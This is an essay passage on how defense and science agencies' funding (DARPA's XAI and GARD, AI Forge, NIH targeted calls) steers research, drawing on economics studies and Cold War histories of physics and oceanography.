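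ROME is the best evidence that defense money reached this later work. Meng and Bau had support from XAI and from SAIL-ON, a DARPA program on machines that meet unfamiliar situations. The paper finds where a language model stores a fact by using a form of activation patching, a technique that AI Forge now aims to scale up. It also gives a method for changing what the model says, for example about the Eiffel Tower, though DARPA had asked for explanations that would help analysts and drone operators. Pentagon money supported this line of research both in its early work labeling units in image networks and in its later work editing language models. Bau went on to lead the National Deep Inference Fabric, which NSF funds.

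ROME has four funders, as in the invented example. DARPA gets one paper with full credit and a quarter of a paper with split credit. Open Philanthropy gets the same, although its grant was specifically for AI alignment and DARPA's contracts were not.

The government began funding research on **control** early by its own standards. When DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge with control as one of its three research areas, only nine of the 2,328 conference papers were mainly about control, and another 34 were about scheming and deception. But Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had set out the basic approach in 2023, and Britain's AI Security Institute was already paying for similar work. If papers on control become more common after 2026, AI Forge will be only one possible cause, because companies also need to contain the agents they sell.

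## How far does money change what scientists study?

Money changes what scientists study, but it moves people who already work near a subject much more easily than anyone else. The best evidence comes from medicine, physics and oceanography, because nobody seems to have measured this for AI. Some of it applies well to AI, since professors in most fields prefer to stay close to what they know, but some applies poorly because AI has rich companies, its papers come out within months, and its best people can earn far more than a grant pays.

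### Four effects that look alike

A program can affect research in four ways:

- It can *start* work that nobody would otherwise have done. The historian Benjamin Wilson argues that the hope of shooting down missiles with lasers in the early 1960s created nonlinear optics, according to Physics Today's *Cold war science*. That field studies light strong enough to change how a material responds to it.
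- It can *bring forward* work that somebody would have done later.
- It can *move* researchers from another topic, which then loses them.
- It can *relabel* work already under way, so that only the description changes.

All four lead to papers that credit the sponsor, so acknowledgments can't distinguish them. A program's final report also won't mention the research that researchers gave up to join.

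The most common real effect of funding is probably that research happens sooner, and the value of this is easy to overestimate. Suppose a $4 million program starts in January 2019, and one of its teams publishes a method for testing models in June 2021. Without the program, another group would have published the same method in June 2023. Firms adopt the method a year after publication, and it saves them $5 million a year until June 2026, when they stop using the kind of model it tests. The method saves firms $20 million in total, but they would have saved $10 million of that without the program.

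| Invented example | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| A team publishes the method | June 2021 | June 2023 |
| Firms start using it | June 2022 | June 2024 |
| The method becomes obsolete | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Total savings | $20 million | $10 million |

The program's effect is the $10 million difference, although its sponsor could truthfully say that the method saved $20 million. The conclusion also depends on the date of the evaluation. An evaluator in 2022 would conclude that the program had started something new, because the method would not yet exist without it. By 2024 the method would have existed anyway.

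AI methods go out of date quickly, so a two-year head start can cover half of a method's useful life. But rival groups also work quickly, so a program may bring a result forward by only six months. In the example, six months would be worth $2.5 million, less than the program cost.

### What it takes to move a scientist

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, has done the most direct work on how funding steers research. He studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where most scientists propose their own ideas but some compete for money that the agency sets aside for a narrow topic, such as pediatric brain tumors. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), he explains that such a competition typically offers $2 million to $3 million.

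Myers first asked whether winning a grant changes what scientists do. Winners and losers differ in many ways, so he used the NIH's review procedure to compare applicants who differed mainly in luck. Reviewers score proposals by scientific field, but each proposal competes for the budget of a particular institute, such as the National Cancer Institute. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances if one institute has less money that year. Myers found that winners published more than comparable losers, and that their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both differences faded after four to five years.

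He then estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to change direction. He had a score for how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to the funding call, which gave more weight to rare shared topics. He also knew how much money was on offer and who applied. If scientists regularly pass up large sums to avoid an unfamiliar subject, those sums can be used to estimate how much they dislike switching.

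Getting scientists to change subject was expensive. A shift of one standard deviation in similarity, which Myers describes as small, takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of an early draft in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). In his online appendix, Myers gives the example of virologists who have just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. Their plausible next projects range from a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine to a new method of tracking genetic changes in viruses, and one standard deviation is one step along that range. Scientists would want to expect about $4 million to change their subject by 30 percent, which is more than any common NIH grant provides.

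The expected value of a grant application is the award multiplied by the chance of winning it. AI Forge's first awards go up to $1.5 million, but if all 129 participating institutions applied and ten won, an application would be worth at most about $116,000 on average.

Familiarity mattered much more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Equipment is part of the reason, since a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000. Training, taste and colleagues' expectations also keep scientists in familiar areas.

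Targeted calls can still be worthwhile. NIH staff told Myers that they use them to fill "portfolio gaps," subjects in which the agency has no active grants, and a call on a neglected subject is more likely to start new research than a call on a busy one. The published version of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) also estimates that the extra cost may be more than offset because the scientists who pursue these grants are more productive.

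### Applying the price to AI

Myers's figures suggest, as a rough guide, that XAI's awards might have been large enough to shift a researcher's direction by one small step, but that the SLES grants and the TAILOR partners' shares were much too small. One would therefore expect professors to apply with something close to their existing work, as the control theorists in SLES did.

DARPA found a cheaper way to get unfamiliar work out of its explainable AI program (XAI) by requiring computer scientists to team up with experimenters. Nobody had to retrain, because each specialist kept doing familiar work on a shared project. Myers's price is for getting one scientist to change topics, and a program can avoid much of that cost by changing who works together.

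The estimated price of getting scientists to change subjects is probably too high for AI. A group that trains image classifiers can study backdoors with the same computers and much of the same code, and can find out within months whether an idea works. The surge in safety papers after ChatGPT's release also suggests that AI researchers switch readily when a subject becomes exciting or useful for getting a job.

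High pay in industry makes it harder for funders to steer research. Doctoral students do much of the work on a grant, and a company can hire them away halfway through. Funders therefore have to compete with company salaries as well as with the professor's other ideas. The NIH's virologists face this problem much less often.

The effect fades after four to five years, which should worry a sponsor more than the price, so counting papers in a program's final year will measure the effect near its peak. David Bau is a counterexample because he has kept working on interpretability since XAI ended, but he was already working on it when XAI began. A proper test would follow XAI's losing bidders as well as its winners, but DARPA doesn't publish a list of losers.

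Looking only at the grant winners can also miss part of the benefit. Myers and Lauren Lanahan studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms and estimated that for every patent the recipients produced, others produced three more because of the grants. GARD's free testing tools could benefit outsiders in the same way, since anyone can download them.

### Does public money replace private money?

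Government funding may not increase the amount of research done. A firm can take a grant and cut its own research budget by the same amount, or the extra demand can raise researchers' pay without increasing their number.

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, tested whether public research money leads to more private research, using data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual French firms. Because governments may favor industries that are already booming, the researchers used only the part of public spending that they could predict from changes in defense research. Countries raise and cut defense budgets mostly because of wars and politics, not because an industry has promising ideas, so an increase in private research that follows is more likely to be a result of the public money.

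Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led, on average, to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research, and that the additional private research raised productivity. More public research in one country also raised private research in the same industry abroad.

Applying the percentage to AI would be a mistake. If firms in an industry spend $10 billion and the government spends $1 billion, the percentage implies that an extra $100 million of public money would attract $500 million to $600 million from firms. If firms spend $100 billion, the same $100 million would attract $5 billion to $6 billion, which is hard to believe. Leading AI companies have far more money than the agencies, and their budgets depend mainly on what they expect to sell.

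The other difficulty is that AI has a shortage of experienced people. A program that hires a robustness specialist from a company, or keeps one at a university, may only affect where that person works. The result also concerns how much research firms do, not which topics they study. The closest example in GARD is its work on IBM's existing library of attacks and defenses, where public and private effort seem to have added together, but this is only one library.

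### When DARPA's way of funding suits a field

Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney argued in 2019 that the DARPA style of funding, with its powerful program managers, suits research with a practical mission, on an early-stage technology, in a field where good ideas don't easily get put to use.

The early stage they meant was the bottom of an "S-curve." A new technology typically improves slowly while people work out the basics, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. At the bottom, firms expect too little profit to invest and academic reviewers want more proof, so a manager who can fund an unusual idea may make a large difference. Halfway up, many others are already investing, so the manager's funding adds less.

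Research on explaining deep networks was at an early stage in 2016, as was research on finding backdoors in 2019. Many researchers were already working on defending image classifiers, but the defenses kept failing, so the technology had hardly begun to improve. A program manager in that field had more to gain from funding better tests, such as GARD's tools, than from funding more defenses.

AI Forge's research on control is also at an early stage, but companies already have reasons to pay for it. AI ideas generally get into use without much trouble, because a technique can go from a paper to a product in months. But an airline can't use a learned component until a regulator accepts the evidence for it, so assurance fits the DARPA model better than most work on chatbots does.

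### Who was using whom in physics?

Historians have argued about this question since 1987, when Paul Forman published a study of American physics after the Second World War. By his figures, the military supplied 96 percent of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954 (cited in Kaiser 2020, in *Cold War Classroom*).

Forman argued that military funding changed the content of physics. According to a 2022 summary in La Vie des idées, physicists had set out to understand the laws of nature, but under this funding they came to pursue technical feats and gadgets. Forman called their belief that they were choosing freely "the illusion of autonomy" and thought they were "far more used by rather than using American society," as quoted in Wang's *The politics of big science in the Cold War*.

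Funding can change what a field studies without changing any scientist's mind. Suppose that 50 of 100 physicists prefer to build atomic clocks, which help ships navigate, and 50 prefer to study the interiors of stars. The Navy pays for 40 of the clock laboratories and 10 of the star laboratories. If only the funded laboratories train students, and each trains the same number, four-fifths of the next generation will learn about clocks, even though no professor changed subjects. This also reconciles Forman with Myers, because a sponsor that finds it expensive to convert scientists can still change a field by choosing which of them train students.

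In his 1990 reply, *Cold war and hot physics*, Daniel Kevles agreed that defense-related agencies were the principal patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957. But he pointed out that physics flourished in several directions under this patronage, which he called a diversification. High-energy particle physics, which looks for the basic constituents of matter, did well alongside microelectronics, which was directly useful to the military. As Wang describes his view, most physicists welcomed this diversification and were not at all unhappy to contribute to national security. They also had some influence over the government, since a committee of scientists had access to the White House from 1951.

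Wang's test case is the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. In 1957 Stanford physicists asked three federal agencies for $78 million to build a two-mile accelerator. They offered little justification beyond its value to their own field. They privately preferred the Office of Naval Research as a sponsor because it tended to give universities more autonomy. Two years later President Eisenhower asked Congress for $100 million for the accelerator, as a show of American determination after Sputnik. The physicists had chosen the question, so Kevles seems right about that. But the government paid for its own reasons, and without Sputnik the proposal might have waited much longer for its support.

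Kevles and Forman are partly answering different questions. Kevles shows that physicists kept control over much of what they did, while Forman is concerned with what physics would have been with other sponsors. Every branch of physics grew, but that doesn't settle Forman's question, because the proportions might still have been different. Since 98 percent of the money came from the military, there was hardly any physics with other funding to use as a comparison.

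In AI, the Pentagon's share of funding is nowhere near that large, and a professor whom DARPA turns down can try NSF, a European call or a company. Forman's argument may apply better to the companies. They decide which models outsiders can examine and hire many of the graduates, so they may limit the choices of even a professor who is free to pick a topic. The clock-laboratory effect could still occur within a small subject. In 2017 few computer scientists ran large studies of explanations, and the students who learned to do so on XAI teams would have been a sizeable part of the next generation.

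### What the Navy's money left out

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, studied American oceanography in her 2021 book *Science on a Mission*. According to La Vie des idées, she now treats it as settled that military money changed American science, and describes how it did, one episode at a time. Watkins and Ohnesorge, in a review with the same title, sort her cases by the kind of influence.

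Some of the influence was productive. Sudden changes of temperature with depth interfered with the Navy's sonar, so it paid oceanographers to study the layer where those changes occur. Almost everyone else had ignored that layer, and the work contributed to a major model of deep-ocean circulation. The Navy also paid for *Alvin*, a small submarine it wanted for warfare and rescue, which scientists later used for basic research.

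Secrecy delayed the acceptance of plate tectonics because only people with a clearance, and therefore only US citizens, could see some of the seafloor data. Mapmakers got around the rule by blurring their data so that colleagues could see the overall picture.

Research suffered most in subjects the Navy didn't need. Marine biology was underfunded for decades, as was research on whether Navy technology harmed sea life. In one exception, oceanographers proposed to measure ocean warming by sending sound through the water, and public pressure forced them to study the effect on marine mammals first. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* suggests that neglect can also delay a discovery. Japanese scientists took the first underwater images of a live giant squid in 2004, and the article, whose account begins in 1965, suggests this could have happened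 much sooner.

XAI had a similar gap, since its measures of explanation did not cover the people whom the software flagged. But oceanography had one dominant funder, while AI has many. European law and NSF's program on fairness supported research on affected people at about the same time, so researchers could find money elsewhere for a question that DARPA left out. Secrecy in AI also has a different source. DARPA pushed GARD's teams to publish, while companies keep the internal workings of their best models to themselves. A professor who studies a smaller public model instead is somewhat like the oceanographers who worked with blurred maps.

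Oreskes concludes that oceanographers who took the Navy's money more often played down a project's real military purpose afterwards than pretended it had one. They still liked to say that they had "painted their projects blue," meaning that they had faked the military value to get funding, perhaps because they believed in basic research or wanted to seem trustworthy. Surveys that ask AI researchers whether DARPA changed their plans could mislead in the same way, because those who say they only changed the title may be mistaken about themselves.

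### Subjects and countries without the program

Without an experiment, the best way to estimate a program's effect would be to compare a funded subject with a similar one that got no program. GARD may allow this comparison, because its teams had to defend systems that process images, video and sound, but not text. If, for example, papers on attacks against image models rose by 80 percent after 2019 while papers on attacks against text models rose by 60 percent, at most the 20-point difference could be attributed to GARD. Nobody seems to have done this count, and the result would be hard to interpret because text models were becoming much more important in the same years for reasons unrelated to GARD.

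Training from human preferences is a clearer example of a subject that grew without a government call for proposals. In June 2017, a month after XAI's teams started, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that software could learn a task from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. They used about 900 of these comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Companies later used the technique to train chatbots. Researchers may not need an agency to point out a problem that stands between a company and a product, but this example is much weaker evidence about problems that no product depends on.

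Other countries are a tempting comparison, but several of them started similar work at about the same time:

- South Korea's science ministry began funding a project on explainable AI in 2017, led by the computer scientist Jaesik Choi.
- Japan's science and technology agency began funding Ichiro Hasuo's project on mathematical methods for cars and other machines in October 2016, ten months before DARPA announced Assured Autonomy. In 2020 it added a program on trustworthy AI.
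- China's national AI plan of July 2017 called for AI that people can interpret more easily, and its main fund for basic research later started a large program on explainable methods.

The Japanese project suggests that even without DARPA, universities would have taken up the problem of machines that learn. Explainability is harder to judge, because South Korea and China acted within about a year of DARPA's XAI solicitation. If officials in Seoul or Beijing were copying DARPA, the research they funded was partly a result of the American program and can't show what would have happened without it. If they were responding to the same advances in deep learning, DARPA's contribution was smaller. Moretti and colleagues found that public research in one country raises private research in others, which makes copying more plausible, though their finding covers firms in the same industry, not governments.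 Telling the two explanations apart would require ministry documents showing what officials had read when they wrote the plans.
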